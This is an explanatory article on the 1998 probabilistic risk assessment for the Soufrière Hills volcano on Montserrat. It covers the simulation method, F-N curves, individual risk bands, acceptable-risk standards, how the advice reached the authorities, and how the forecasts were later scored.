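The danger to a family in Salem depended on the 1 in 125 chance of a large dome collapse, and also on which way the collapse went, how much of the district the flow covered, and whether the family was at home. The January 1998 assessment combined all of these in one simulation. Baxter and colleagues knew of no earlier formal, quantitative risk assessment for an erupting volcano.

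### From a probability to a number of deaths

The scientists arranged the possible events on a logic tree, their version of the event tree. For each event they had a most likely probability (the mode) and a lowest and highest plausible value. The analysts turned these into a Beta distribution, a smooth hump that lies between two limits and can lean to either side:

f(x) ∝ (x − a)^(α−1) × (b − x)^(β−1)

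Here a and b are the lowest and highest values, and α and β set the shape. A common way to find the shape from the mode m is:

α = 1 + 4(m − a)/(b − a) and β = 1 + 4(b − m)/(b − a)

This gives a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. If the highest value is further from the mode than the lowest is, the mean is larger than the mode.

An event kills people only if it reaches them, so the analysts multiplied its probability by conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the wind blows toward a district or that the dome collapses in a particular direction. They gave these conditional probabilities Beta distributions too.

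They then needed the number of people in the way. A government count in November 1997 let them divide the 4,089 residents among five zones, numbered from 5, nearest the volcano, to 1, in the far north. For each scenario they had a range for the percentage of each zone's population that the event would hit, which came from a working group's judgment for flows and from ash and roof calculations for falling ash. Finally they multiplied by a vulnerability factor between 0.5 and 1, which allowed for the time of day, any warning, and whether people were near shelter. A factor of 1 made no allowance for any of these. For one event:

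deaths = sum over the zones of (people × share hit × vulnerability)

The vulnerability factor could reduce a death toll by half at most. This limit seems prudent for flows and surges, because Aspinall puts the chance of death for someone in their path close to 100 percent, and the observatory could not guarantee a warning.

### One branch by hand

The inputs below are illustrative, chosen to give results near the published figures of a 1 in 125 probability and 15 deaths for a dome collapse of 30 million cubic metres that sends flows down the Belham valley.

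| Input | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the collapse in six months | 0.5% | 2% | 8% | 2.75% |
| Chance that it goes down the Belham valley | 10% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Share of zone 4 that the flow hits | 2% | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| Vulnerability | | 0.9 | | 0.9 |

Multiplying the means gives a 0.825 percent chance of such a flow, or 1 in 121. Zone 4 had 134 residents, so the flow would kill 134 × 0.12 × 0.9, or about 14.5 people. This branch adds 0.00825 × 14.5, or 0.12 deaths, to the six-month average.

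The computer draws a value from each distribution instead of using the means. In one iteration it might draw 3.1 percent for the collapse, 26 percent for the direction and 17 percent for the share hit. The first two multiply to a 0.8 percent chance of a fatal flow, and the third implies about 20 deaths. The simplest next step is to draw another random number to decide whether the flow happens in that simulated half-year, which it usually does not. In 10,000 iterations, this branch would produce about 80 fatal flows with different death tolls. The analyst runs every branch the same way, adds up the deaths in each iteration, and counts how often the total reaches 1, 5, 10 and so on.

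Using only the most likely values would give a lower answer. The chance of the flow would be 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6 percent, and the death toll would be 12, which gives an average of 0.07 deaths instead of 0.12. The experts' high values raise the average because their low values don't offset them. If the highest plausible chance of the collapse were 14 percent instead of 8, the mean chance would rise from 2.75 to 3.75 percent with the best estimate unchanged.

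The analysts tested this by running two simulations that differed only in the upper limits on the event probabilities, so most of the published results are pairs of numbers. A chance of "9 to 13 percent" means that one simulation gave 9 percent and the other 13. It is not a 90 percent range like those the experts gave, and the true value could easily lie outside it.

### What the simulation found

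The analysts ran the same eruption scenarios against four distributions of the population. The first was the actual distribution, with 134 people still living in zone 4, inside the Exclusion Zone. In the second, everyone was outside the Exclusion Zone. In the third, everyone was north of Lawyer's Mountain, in zones 1 and 2, and in the fourth, everyone was in zone 1. The table shows the probability of at least a given number of deaths within six months.

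| Deaths | Current situation | Strict exclusion | North of Lawyer's Mountain | All in zone 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 9–13% | 0.35–0.5% | 0.18–0.22% | 0.12–0.15% |
| 5 or more | 2.5–5% | 0.32–0.45% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| 10 or more | 1.0–1.5% | 0.26–0.35% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| 50 or more | 0.3–1.0% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

Five deaths was a practical threshold because the assessment assumed that more than five casualties, counting both deaths and life-threatening injuries, would overwhelm the island's emergency services.

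Strict exclusion, which moved 134 people, about 3 percent of the population, cut the chance of any death by a factor of 26. Nearly all the risk of a few deaths came from moderate dome collapses, whose flows would reach zone 4 and mostly stop there. The chance of 50 or more deaths fell much less, from between 0.3 and 1.0 percent to 0.2 percent, because the surges and very large flows that could kill 50 people would also reach zone 3, around Woodlands. Emptying Woodlands as well would have cut that chance to 0.03 percent.

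Adding up the scenario probabilities by hand approximately reproduces the main results. Baxter and colleagues ranked eleven scenarios by probability. The most likely, with a 1 in 10 chance, was a 10 million cubic metre collapse that would kill about five people. The least likely were collapses followed by a sideways blast, which would kill 190 or more and had a chance of 1 in 10,000 at most. The eleven probabilities add up to 11.3 percent, which is within the simulation's range of 9 to 13 percent for the chance of at least one death. The scenarios expected to kill ten or more add up to 1.3 percent, and those expected to kill 50 or more to 0.3 percent, both also within the published ranges.

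The two methods no longer agree at five deaths, where simple addition still gives 11.3 percent and the simulation gives 2.5 to 5 percent. The most probable scenario has an expected death toll of exactly five. Simple addition counts it as five deaths every time, but in a simulation it will often kill three or four.

### Reading an F-N curve

An F-N curve plots the same results, with the number of deaths N along the bottom and the probability of N or more deaths up the side. Both scales are usually logarithmic, so frequent small accidents and rare disasters fit on the same graph. The curve never rises as N increases, because any event that kills at least 50 people also kills at least 10.

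A reader can start from either axis. Starting at 10 deaths on the bottom axis and going up to the curve for the current situation gives a probability of 1.0 to 1.5 percent. Starting at a probability of 1 in 1,000 and going across gives a death toll, and the assessment listed these as well:

| Where people live | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current situation | 10 | 120 | 200 |
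| Strict exclusion | 1 | 90 | 180 |
| North of Lawyer's Mountain | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| All in zone 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 |

The two tables do not match exactly. Under strict exclusion the chance of any death is at most 0.5 percent, so the number of deaths listed at 1 in 100 should be zero, not one. Baxter and colleagues attribute such differences to representing each hazard by a few fixed sizes instead of a continuous range, and to running only 10,000 iterations, which is few for events this rare.

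A steep stretch of the curve means that many of the possible disasters are of about that size, and a flat stretch means that few are. Under strict exclusion, the curve is nearly flat at first. The chance of ten or more deaths is about 70 percent of the chance of any deaths, so most eruptions that killed anyone would kill at least ten people. For the current population, the curve falls steeply up to about ten deaths, as moderate dome collapses stop contributing. It then flattens before falling again beyond 100 deaths, where the largest surges and flows stop contributing too.

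Aspinall and Wadge point out that F-N curves for industrial accidents are typically close to straight lines, while the volcanic ones have humps because a volcano can harm people in several ways. They consider this one reason why decisions about a volcano are harder. An official cannot sum up the risk in one number and a slope, and a measure that removes one hump may leave the next one untouched, as strict exclusion did.

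Part of the downward slope reflects how volcanoes behave. Sparks and Aspinall note in *Volcanic Activity* that small events occur 10 to 20 times a month around the world, while eruptions of more than 10 cubic kilometres occur about once a century. The rest of the slope depends on where people live, so the curve would change if the authorities moved everybody, even with no change in the volcano.

The curve is needed because individual risk does not show whether people would die together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 people on an island has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed in a year. If they die in unrelated accidents, the chance that at least one dies is 63 percent, and a year with ten deaths is extremely unlikely. If the only danger is an eruption that would kill everyone, there is a 99.9 percent chance that nobody dies and a 0.1 percent chance that all 1,000 do.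 Individual risk is the same in both cases, and so is the average of one death a year.

### The individual risks don't fit the other results

The assessment also gave a yearly risk of death for one person living in each zone. Multiplying each risk by the zone's population, then halving the result because the assessment covered six months, gives the average number of deaths implied for that zone.

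| Zone | People | Yearly risk for one person | Implied deaths in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Richmond Hill and Cork Hill, evacuated) | 0 | 1 in 100 | 0 |
| 4 (Salem) | 134 | 1 in 450 | 0.149 |
| 3 (Woodlands) | 619 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.062 |
| 2 (north of Lawyer's Mountain) | 2,248 | 1 in 120,000 | 0.009 |
| 1 (far north) | 1,088 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.003 |
| Total | 4,089 | | 0.22 |

The ranked scenarios, as worked out earlier, imply about 1.0 deaths, some four and a half times as many.

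The F-N results can settle which of the two is out of line, because the average number of deaths is the sum of the probabilities of one or more, two or more, three or more, and so on. (An event that kills three people counts once in each of the first three.) The lower of the two simulations gives 9 percent for one or more. The chance of two, three, four or five or more must each be at least the 2.5 percent for five or more, and the same reasoning applies up to 50:

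0.09 + 4 × 0.025 + 5 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.003 = 0.36

So the average cannot be below 0.36 deaths, even without counting disasters that kill more than 50 people. A smooth curve through the published points gives an average of roughly 0.65 for the lower simulation and 1.25 for the higher, and the ranked scenarios' 1.0 lies between them. The individual risks are inconsistent with these figures, and the same is true for the other three population distributions.

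| Where people live | Deaths implied by the individual risks | Fewest deaths the F-N results allow |
|---|---|---|
| Current situation | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Strict exclusion | 0.079 | 0.11 |
| North of Lawyer's Mountain | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| All in zone 1 | 0.010 | 0.013 |

The gap matters most in Salem. Baxter and colleagues expected flows from moderate dome collapses to stay mainly within zones 4 and 5, and nobody lived in zone 5. If a 1 in 10 chance of five deaths is spread over 134 people, each has a 1 in 268 chance of dying in six months, or about 1 in 134 in a year. The annual risk from that scenario alone is more than three times the published 1 in 450, which was meant to cover every hazard.

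Baxter and colleagues explain the small differences between the two F-N tables, but not this larger one. Someone may have forgotten to double the six-month risks when converting them to yearly ones. The individual risks would then imply 0.45 deaths, which is consistent with the F-N results but still less than half of what the ranked scenarios imply. The analysts may also have calculated the individual risks from the most likely values and the rest from the full distributions, which would make the individual risks lower, as in the worked branch. The ranked death tolls leave out mitigation, but this cannot account for a factor of four and a half, because the vulnerability factor can reduce deaths by half at most. The expected toll of five for the moderate collapse may also be a little high.

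A reader of the report in 1998 could have found the discrepancy with a calculator. According to the report, there was no time to take the results back to the scientists for comment, a normal step in this kind of assessment that might have caught the discrepancy.

### What the error analysis measured

Two runs of the same simulation give slightly different answers because they use different random numbers. Baxter and colleagues say that 10,000 iterations limited this error to a few percent, which is right for common outcomes but not for rare ones. In 10,000 iterations, an outcome with a 10 percent chance turns up about 1,000 times, give or take 30. An outcome with a 1 in 1,000 chance turns up about ten times, give or take three, and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance has a 37 percent chance of not turning up at all.

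The analysts reduced the problem with Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides each input distribution into slices of equal probability and draws from every slice, so it cannot miss the extreme values of any one input. It can still miss a rare combination of inputs, such as a very large explosion on a day when the wind blows north.

On 16 February 1998, Aspinall added an analysis of this error to the report. He reran the simulation for the current population ten times, changing only the random seed. At the 1 in 1,000 level, the runs gave between 90 and 165 deaths, compared with 120 in the original table. As expected, the spread was wider at lower probabilities.

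The published curve came from one run and lay near the 84th percentile of the spread of repeat runs. The January text, which also mentions ten repeat runs, had put it near or above the 95th, but with ten runs a 95th percentile depends almost entirely on the highest one or two. Aspinall described the published curve as "suitably conservative" because it was on the high side. However, it was high by chance, and another starting number could as easily have given a low one. It would have been better to publish the average of the ten runs, which has about a third of the noise, and then openly add any deliberate safety margin.

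The January text also said that the differences between the four population distributions would be significant at any reasonable level of confidence. Aspinall qualified this in February. At the 1 in 1,000 level, the lower edge of the range for the current situation just overlapped the upper edge for strict exclusion, so that difference was marginal, but it did not overlap the range for moving everyone north of Lawyer's Mountain. At the other end of the curve, no random sequence could make a 10 percent chance of any death look like a 0.4 percent chance.

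None of this tests whether the inputs were right. If the true chance of a moderate dome collapse toward Salem was 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 10, the chance of any death was about 6 percent, but all ten runs would still have clustered around 11 percent. The analysts' change to the upper limits raised the chance of 50 or more deaths from 0.3 to 1.0 percent, a larger effect than sampling noise, which would be only about 10 to 20 percent of either figure.

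Errors in the inputs may also have been linked. If the scientists had underestimated how much fresh magma was arriving from below, they would probably have set the chances of large collapses, explosions and surges all too low. When a simulation draws each probability separately, high values for some can offset low values for others, which makes the total look more certain than it is. The events were linked too, since every major period of explosions up to then had followed a major dome collapse. The logic tree included some of these sequences, such as a collapse that sets off a sideways blast.

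Running more iterations of the simulation cannot reveal a scenario that nobody put on the tree. The ranked list leaves out an eruption 100 times as intense as the one in September 1996. Suppose such an eruption would kill 2,000 people. If its probability over six months were 1 in 75,000, the worldwide average rate, it would add 0.03 deaths to the average, which hardly matters. If only the few dozen active volcanoes could produce one, the probability would be 1 in 2,500 and it would add 0.8 deaths, nearly as much as the eleven listed scenarios together. The simulation could not help the scientists choose between these rates.

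The analysts also left out some harms on purpose. They did not estimate injuries, they treated lung disease from ash separately, and Aspinall notes that the risk analyses left out lahars, which are volcanic mudflows. Their figures for strict exclusion assumed that nobody would enter the closed area, although the people killed in June 1997 had done so. If an average of 20 people were in zone 5, where the published risk of death was 1 in 100 a year for each person, they would add 0.1 expected deaths in six months. That is more than the individual risks imply for all the other residents under strict exclusion.

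### Comparing places to live

Baxter and colleagues called their findings preliminary but robust enough to inform decisions, and Aspinall's February analysis bases that claim on the differences between the population distributions. These differences are more trustworthy than any single figure because the analysts used the same eruption probabilities for all four distributions, so an error in the probabilities affects all four. If every event was really twice as likely as the scientists thought, the chance of any death would be about 18 to 26 percent now and 0.7 to 1.0 percent under strict exclusion. Both original estimates would have been too low by a factor of two, but strict exclusion would still cut the risk by a factor of 26.

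The ranking of the options is even less sensitive to errors in the probabilities. In nearly every scenario a hazard would hit a smaller share of people further from the volcano, so moving people north reduces deaths whatever the probabilities are. No mistake about the chance of a surge could make Salem safer than the far north. Officials therefore hardly needed the simulation to identify the safest option. But to weigh the gain in safety against making several hundred people leave Woodlands, they needed to know how large the gain was, and that does depend on the probabilities.

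The estimated benefit of strict exclusion is less reliable because the scientists were not equally wrong about every hazard. Strict exclusion mainly reduced the risk from moderate dome collapses, which the observatory had watched many times. The remaining risk came largely from surges, whose causes nobody understood well. Based on the ranked list, strict exclusion cuts the chance of a fatal event from 11.3 to about 0.5 percent, a factor of 23. If surges from collapsing eruption columns were really ten times as likely as listed, it would cut the chance from 13.5 to 2.7 percent, a factor of only 5. Strict exclusion would still be worthwhile, but the case for evacuating Woodlands too would be much stronger.

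Leaving a scenario out of the tree distorts the comparison in a different way. Including an eruption that devastated the whole island would add the same amount to the risk of every option, so moving north would avoid the same number of deaths but a smaller proportion of the total. Comparisons of options should therefore consider the difference in expected deaths as well as the ratio.

Estimates of the volcano's risk and of the risk from other dangers share almost no errors that would cancel when the two are compared. Aspinall and Wadge reproduce a graph from 2003 that shows F-N curves for hurricanes and earthquakes on Montserrat beside the volcano's, and they call those two curves rudimentary. In 1998 Baxter and colleagues concluded that the volcanic risk in the far north was probably comparable to, or less than, the risk from the island's other natural hazards. If the scientists had underestimated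 the volcanic risk by a factor of five, the hurricane figures would not have been wrong by the same factor, so this conclusion about the far north is weaker than the conclusion that people were much safer in the north than in Salem.

Aspinall and Wadge explain that the scientists kept the same method from 1997 onwards so that the results would be comparable. A constant bias in the method would cancel out when one assessment is compared with the next. But Aspinall, describing the curves from December 1997 to December 1999, points out that they strictly followed "the scientists' perceptions" of conditions at the volcano. A lower curve could mean that the volcano had become less dangerous or that the experts had become less worried, and the two would look the same on the graph.

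## Giving the figures to the authorities and keeping them current

In August and September 1997, the observatory gave officials its estimates of the chance that a long explosive eruption or a large surge would cause casualties in the north of Montserrat. Baxter and colleagues report that officials could not tell whether the figures meant the north was "safe". The observatory had already called Salem unsafe and recommended evacuating it completely, so officials wanted a similar verdict on the north, where the evacuees would have to go.

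A probability alone cannot determine whether something is safe, because that also depends on how much danger people are willing to accept. Nobody had settled on an acceptable level in 1997.

### Turning the numbers into words

The January 1998 assessment used a scale that the Chief Medical Officer for England and Wales had published in 1996 to describe health risks, including those of medical treatment. Each band covers a range of yearly risk. The table shows the Montserrat districts alongside the everyday British risks of death that Baxter and colleagues listed for comparison.

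| Band | Yearly chance of death | Everyday example | District in January 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Above 1 in 100 | None listed | Richmond Hill and Cork Hill, if people returned |
| Moderate | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Smoking ten cigarettes a day | Salem |
| Low | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Influenza, road accidents | Woodlands |
| Very low | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Playing football, accidents at home | None |
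| Minimal | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Railway accidents | Everywhere north of Lawyer's Mountain |
| Negligible | Below 1 in a million | Lightning | None |

According to the notes to the scale, "safe" should be used only for negligible risk, which is still not zero. The published risk was about eight times the negligible limit just north of Lawyer's Mountain and five times the limit in the far north, so by this definition no part of Montserrat was safe. But the notes also describe a minimal risk as one that does not generally affect normal life if people take reasonable precautions, which was probably closer to what the officials wanted to know.

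The word "safe" nevertheless returned in February 2007, when the island's Ministry of Agriculture, Land, Housing and the Environment published its *Montserrat Risk Map*. The map divides Montserrat by a single line into a "Safe Area" and an "Unsafe Area". This works as an instruction about where people may go, but it is misleading as a description of risk because the danger does not change abruptly at the line.

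Baxter and colleagues preferred bands to exact odds because they considered the precision of the odds uncertain. The bands hide some errors. The individual risks in the assessment were too low, by a factor of up to four and a half, to be consistent with its other results. Multiplying every figure by four and a half would leave Woodlands in the low band and put Salem on the border between moderate and high, but it would move everywhere north of Lawyer's Mountain from minimal to very low.

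Few readers would realise that this was a change for the worse, since in ordinary English "very low" does not mean a greater risk than "minimal". *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment* (Donovan, Eiser and Sparks, 2017) reviews research showing that people react to the wording of such scales and to how bad the consequences would be, so the same word suggests different numbers to different people. A risk can also rise almost tenfold without leaving its band. It is better to print the odds and the word together, as the assessment did for each district.

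The everyday comparisons have a different weakness. Baxter and colleagues reproduced a second scale, which describes a risk by the size of community in which one adverse event would be expected: a street for 1 in 100, a village for 1 in 1,000 and a small town for 1 in 10,000. That suits influenza, which kills a few people every year, but the main danger in Woodlands was that dozens of people would die on one day after years without a death.

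### What level of risk to accept

Baxter and colleagues suggested that individuals might tolerate a risk in the low band for a limited time if it brought them some important benefit and the authorities controlled it properly. They thought a moderate risk was perhaps only marginally tolerable, in exceptional circumstances, and a high risk was more than most people would be comfortable with. They added that people accept risks they have chosen more readily than risks imposed on them.

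There was no accepted scale for disasters that kill many people at once, so the scientists offered comparisons. They put the yearly earthquake risk for someone in a vulnerable part of Kingston, Jamaica, such as a steep hillside, at about 1 in 25,000. The earthquake risk on Montserrat, which people tacitly accepted, was slightly lower than that but almost certainly higher than the volcanic risk north of Lawyer's Mountain. Kingston also had about a 1 in 250 chance of an earthquake that would kill hundreds. That comparison is less helpful because Kingston is a large city, while a few hundred deaths on Montserrat would have been 5 to 10 percent of the remaining population.

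Two British figures are stricter. According to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, an industrial disaster with 100 or more casualties seemed tolerable only if its frequency was below 1 in 10,000. For floods in east London that would cause 100 to 1,000 casualties, people tolerated a chance somewhat better than 1 in 1,000.

Baxter and colleagues did not compare Montserrat's risk with these standards, but their results make the comparison possible. With people still living in Salem, the chance of at least 120 deaths was 1 in 1,000 over six months, or about 1 in 500 a year, which is worse than both standards. Strictly enforcing the Exclusion Zone hardly helped, because there was still a 1 in 1,000 chance of at least 90 deaths over six months. Moving everyone north of Lawyer's Mountain cut the chance of at least 50 deaths to 1 in 10,000 over six months, easily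 within the flood standard and probably close to the industrial one. Anyone applying British standards to Montserrat would therefore have evacuated Woodlands as well as Salem.

That does not mean the authorities should have done so. The people of Woodlands bore their risk to stay in their own homes on an island with little room left, whereas the neighbours of a chemical plant bear theirs for somebody else's profit. But a government that accepts a higher risk for this reason can say so and give a figure. Aspinall and Wadge reported in 2015 that neither Montserrat nor anywhere else had established criteria for tolerable volcanic risk. They think a crisis makes the lack of criteria worse, because individuals may accept a high risk for themselves while society wants to avoid casualties.

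### What the committee published

The SAC expressed its results in four ways. In its preliminary statement and its report, it generally stated whether the overall risk in the populated part of the island had risen, fallen or stayed the same. It gave societal risk as an F-N curve and individual risk as the yearly chance of death in each area. For people who worked in particular areas under certain conditions, it gave the extra risk that the volcano added to their jobs.

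Working in a closed area can be much less risky than living there. If living there full-time carries a yearly risk of 1 in 100, somebody who works there 40 hours a week for 48 weeks, or 22 percent of the year, has a risk of about 1 in 460, assuming the danger is the same at all hours. The 1998 assessment gave almost exactly this risk for a full-time resident of Salem. A lookout and a waiting vehicle might reduce the worker's risk further.

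Officials liked a chart that placed the individual risks on a ladder beside familiar dangers and occupations. The scale was logarithmic, so equal distances on the ladder meant equal ratios of risk. Aspinall and Wadge think individual risk can influence people more than societal risk does, because many people base their decisions on their own chance of dying.

The areas in these calculations came from the official hazard zones, so moving a zone boundary can change a published risk even when the volcano has not changed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 people live beside a river where the yearly risk is 1 in 200, and 450 live up the hill where it is 1 in 20,000. If one zone covers them all, its average risk is about 1 in 1,800, which is in the low band, even though the people beside the river face a moderate risk.

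The committee published each assessment within a few weeks, as a four- or five-page summary and a much longer report with all the technical analysis. A short summary needs careful wording. In one passage of the January 1998 assessment, Baxter and colleagues gave a 1 in 10 chance of "less than five fatalities", when they meant the chance of at least one. Read literally, the phrase implies a 9 in 10 chance of five deaths or more. They worded it correctly in their conclusions.

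### When an assessment expires

The SAC's forecasts typically covered the next twelve months, but Aspinall and Wadge treat an assessment as valid only until the next significant event, because the experts judged the probabilities for a volcano in a particular condition. If a large part of the dome collapses, less rock is left to feed further flows, but on Montserrat major collapses had also preceded the main periods of explosions. Some probabilities therefore fall while others rise, and the earlier risk total is out of date.

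This does not make the old figure wrong, because a forecast made in May for the following year should already allow for a possible collapse in June. But an official who still uses the May figure after the collapse is ignoring what the scientists have since learned.

The 1998 assessment was valid for six months, but Baxter and colleagues listed three reasons to redo it sooner: activity rising to a new peak, an important unexpected event, and significant new information, for example from monitoring. They converted its results to yearly risks so that readers could compare them with other dangers, but warned against assuming that the next six months would be like the first. The yearly figure is a rate, so somebody who lived in Salem for just those six months faced half the published yearly risk.

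No rule defines a significant event, so people have to judge whether one has happened. After such an event, the authorities have no current risk figures until the committee next meets, and they depend on the observatory's daily advice in the meantime.

The committee updated the probabilities each time but kept the 1997 method, partly so that the assessments stayed comparable. Aspinall and Wadge add that a major change in concepts, models or assumptions could produce large differences in the results, which would make officials doubtful and confuse the public. If the estimated risk in a district doubled, for example, residents would want to know whether the volcano had become more dangerous or the method had changed.

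Keeping the same method may leave a known fault in it for years. An analyst can avoid this by running the old and new methods side by side for one or two assessments and publishing both results, which shows how much of any change comes from the method. Aspinall and Wadge acknowledge that the committee altered how it formulated and presented its advice as the volcano and the authorities' requirements changed.

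### Who drew the boundaries

The observatory gave day-to-day advice and the SAC provided the longer-term outlook, but the authorities made the decisions. Their main signal for restricting access was the hazard level, which the observatory could recommend changing. Under a 1996 emergency law, the Governor, who represents the British Crown on the island, could order people to leave. According to *Modelling risk and risking models* (Donovan and Oppenheimer, 2015), the Governor did so in consultation with the local government, through an advisory committee on disasters, and generally based on scientific advice.

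The authorities redesigned the zones several times. *Trajectories of social vulnerability during the Soufrière Hills volcanic crisis* maps an early version with seven zones, A to G, and alert levels from 0 to 5. At level 5 nobody could enter zones A to D. Residents had to know both the zone and the day's level, and there were 42 combinations. The authorities later replaced the seven zones with three broad ones, and in August 2008 they introduced the present system, in which a hazard level determines access to each zone. Small zones let people use more of the island when the volcano is quiet, but they are harder to remember and to police.

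The history of Salem shows how hard it is to trace a boundary decision to a particular piece of advice. On 3 September 1997 the observatory recommended full evacuation and advised the government to start moving important infrastructure and group housing north from Woodlands and Olveston, the next districts up the coast. That month the Chief Medical Officer also advised people to leave Salem and neighbouring Frith, but because of the silica in the ash. Medical advisers had estimated that about 10 percent of people in the worst-affected areas might develop small nodules visible on chest X-rays if their exposure continued for six years or more. This was a reason to move, though not immediately. Explosions then dropped ash across the island for a month.

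By January 1998 Salem was inside the Exclusion Zone, but the November count had found 134 people still living in the zone that contained it. Most residents had left, but the observatory's warning, the medical advice and the explosions could each have persuaded them, and nobody can now separate these influences. Baxter and colleagues urged the authorities to enforce the boundary, and suggested withdrawing services from the closed area and providing housing further north.

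For May 2003, Aspinall and Wadge show one F-N curve for the population as it was and a lower one for a larger evacuation area, so officials could see how much moving the boundary would reduce the risk. But they write that the authorities did not formally explain to the SAC why they changed boundaries, and that few if any of the many decisions can be directly linked to specific SAC advice. The authorities did not use cost-benefit analysis or a set probability that would trigger an evacuation.

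Aspinall and Wadge say that most decisions were consistent with the risks the scientists had assessed. This is weak evidence that the assessments influenced the decisions, because the observatory, the committee and the government were all reacting to the same volcano. Their stronger evidence is that several later pyroclastic flows travelled further towards the populated areas than before, and could easily have killed or injured people if the authorities had not updated the access restrictions. They report that the volcano killed nobody between June 1997 and the time they wrote. The restrictions deserve much of the credit, but the record does not show how much the calculated risks contributed beyond the observatory's daily warnings.

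### Whether residents trusted and understood the advice

Baxter and colleagues acknowledged that the effectiveness of the warning procedures was largely unknown in 1998, because nobody had measured how residents responded to warnings. The observatory gave the public daily reports on the volcano, but the authorities had not acted on a recommendation to install sirens in the centre and north of the island.

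The scientists thought residents had learned a great deal about the volcano, but saw some evidence that this made them less responsive to warnings unless they could see the danger for themselves. It was hard to convince people that the volcano was becoming dangerous when it had looked harmless for weeks. Baxter and colleagues also expected people to treat warnings as predictions and conclude that most were wrong, so they wanted the authorities to explain false alarms in advance.

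Later research, including work by Haynes and colleagues in 2008, found that people have a good deal of trust in scientists as a group. But the deaths inside the closed area in June 1997 had already shown that trust does not guarantee that people will follow advice. Baxter and colleagues put more faith in enforcing the zones than in better warnings.

### The argument with social scientists

In 2012 the Cambridge geographers Amy Donovan, Clive Oppenheimer and Michael Bravo published *Social studies of volcanology*, about how scientists at active volcanoes produce knowledge and give advice. Aspinall responded in *Comment on "Social studies of volcanology"* (2012), and they answered him in *Reply to comment from W.P. Aspinall on "Social studies of volcanology"*. They had not meant to discuss elicitation in detail, and they broadly agreed with him that Cooke's method increases objectivity and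 quantifies at least some of the uncertainty. They also accepted his point that it leaves a record of what the scientists judged, which matters when somebody may sue them. (In 2012 an Italian court convicted scientists over reassuring statements made before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, although an appeal court later cleared them.)

They still argued that elicitation is "epistemologically, psychologically and probabilistically subjective". They did not think this a fatal fault, because it lets experts apply intuition and experience that a stricter method would exclude.

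Aspinall would have little reason to dispute that the probabilities are subjective, since the subtitle of Cooke's 1991 book on the method is *Opinion and subjective probability in science*. Seed questions test the opinions but don't turn them into measurements. There is also evidence for the psychological part of the claim. In 2011 Donovan and colleagues, this time including Sparks, the first chair of the SAC, asked volcano observatory scientists around the world about the chance of a major eruption at their own volcanoes within 3, 30 and 300 years. The scientists answered on a seven-point verbal scale and as "1 chance in" some number, and also gave the period within which an eruption was certain or had an even chance. The answers of 71 percent of respondents were inconsistent in some way. For example, it is inconsistent to give an even chance of an eruption within 20 years and a 1 in 5 chance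 within 30. Some respondents were uncomfortable giving any number.

The survey was a questionnaire with no discussion or facilitator. In a proper elicitation, someone can point out the contradiction and ask the expert to reconsider, so the survey is a better argument for careful procedure than against asking for probabilities.

Donovan and Oppenheimer raise the more serious difficulty that science and policy overlap, although in theory scientists assess the risk and governments decide what to do about it. On Montserrat, models helped to place the lines on hazard maps, and elicitation supplied the probabilities of the events those lines represented. Somebody has to choose where a line goes. Its position may decide whether residents can insure their houses, and they can object that it depends on what the modellers assumed. Donovan and Oppenheimer want scientists to be open about the assumptions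 and social influences behind an assessment, and to describe in words the uncertainties that the numbers leave out.

In 1998, Baxter and colleagues wrote that the authorities "must take firm action" to enforce the zones, which is a policy recommendation. They also advised decision-makers to add a margin of safety for the uncertainties, although the published curve was already on the high side. It was the government's job to decide how cautious to be and to defend that decision in public.

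## Checking the forecasts against what the volcano did

The Montserrat assessments gave probabilities for defined events over stated periods, so anyone can compare them with what the volcano did, but a single comparison is weak evidence of whether the forecasts were accurate. In January 1998 the scientists put the chance of at least one death in the next six months at about 10 percent, and nobody died. That outcome would also have been consistent with a forecast of 1 percent or 30 percent. We would need a long series of forecasts to find out whether events given a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten.

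### Scoring a probability

Weather forecasters score such a series with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. But the score means little on its own, because anyone can get a low one on rare events by always giving them a small probability. The Brier skill score therefore compares the forecaster with a baseline, a forecast that somebody could have made without the expertise:

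Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and scores have no lower limit. The score depends heavily on the baseline. The table gives the skill of a 10 percent forecast, like the one for deaths in January 1998, against four baselines.

| Baseline | Skill if the event does not happen | Skill if it happens | Skill over many such forecasts, if one event in ten happens |
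|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.96 | −2.24 | +0.64 |
| 20% | +0.75 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| 12% | +0.31 | −0.05 | +0.004 |
| 5% | −3.00 | +0.10 | +0.03 |

A 50 percent baseline represents a forecaster who has no idea whether anyone will die. A 20 percent baseline could have come from the record, because one of the five half-years between July 1995 and December 1997 included deaths. The 10 percent forecast looks almost perfect against the first baseline, good against the second, and very poor against a 5 percent baseline, although the outcome in all three comparisons is the same: nobody died.

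The last column is for a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right. Even this forecaster gains almost nothing over a baseline of 12 percent, because the baseline is also nearly right. A single forecast gets a positive score whenever it is closer to the outcome than the baseline is. If the event doesn't happen, any forecast below the baseline gets a positive score, however unreasonable it was.

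### The committee's test of its own forecasts

Few groups that advise governments on rare dangers have scored their own forecasts, but Aspinall and Wadge used the Brier skill score to test 110 of the probabilities that the SAC and its predecessor had given for hazard scenarios. Of the 75 they classed as life-critical, 83 percent, or about 62, had positive skill. They concluded that the experts had beaten an "uninformed" baseline in the great majority of cases and that the process had proved its value to the authorities.

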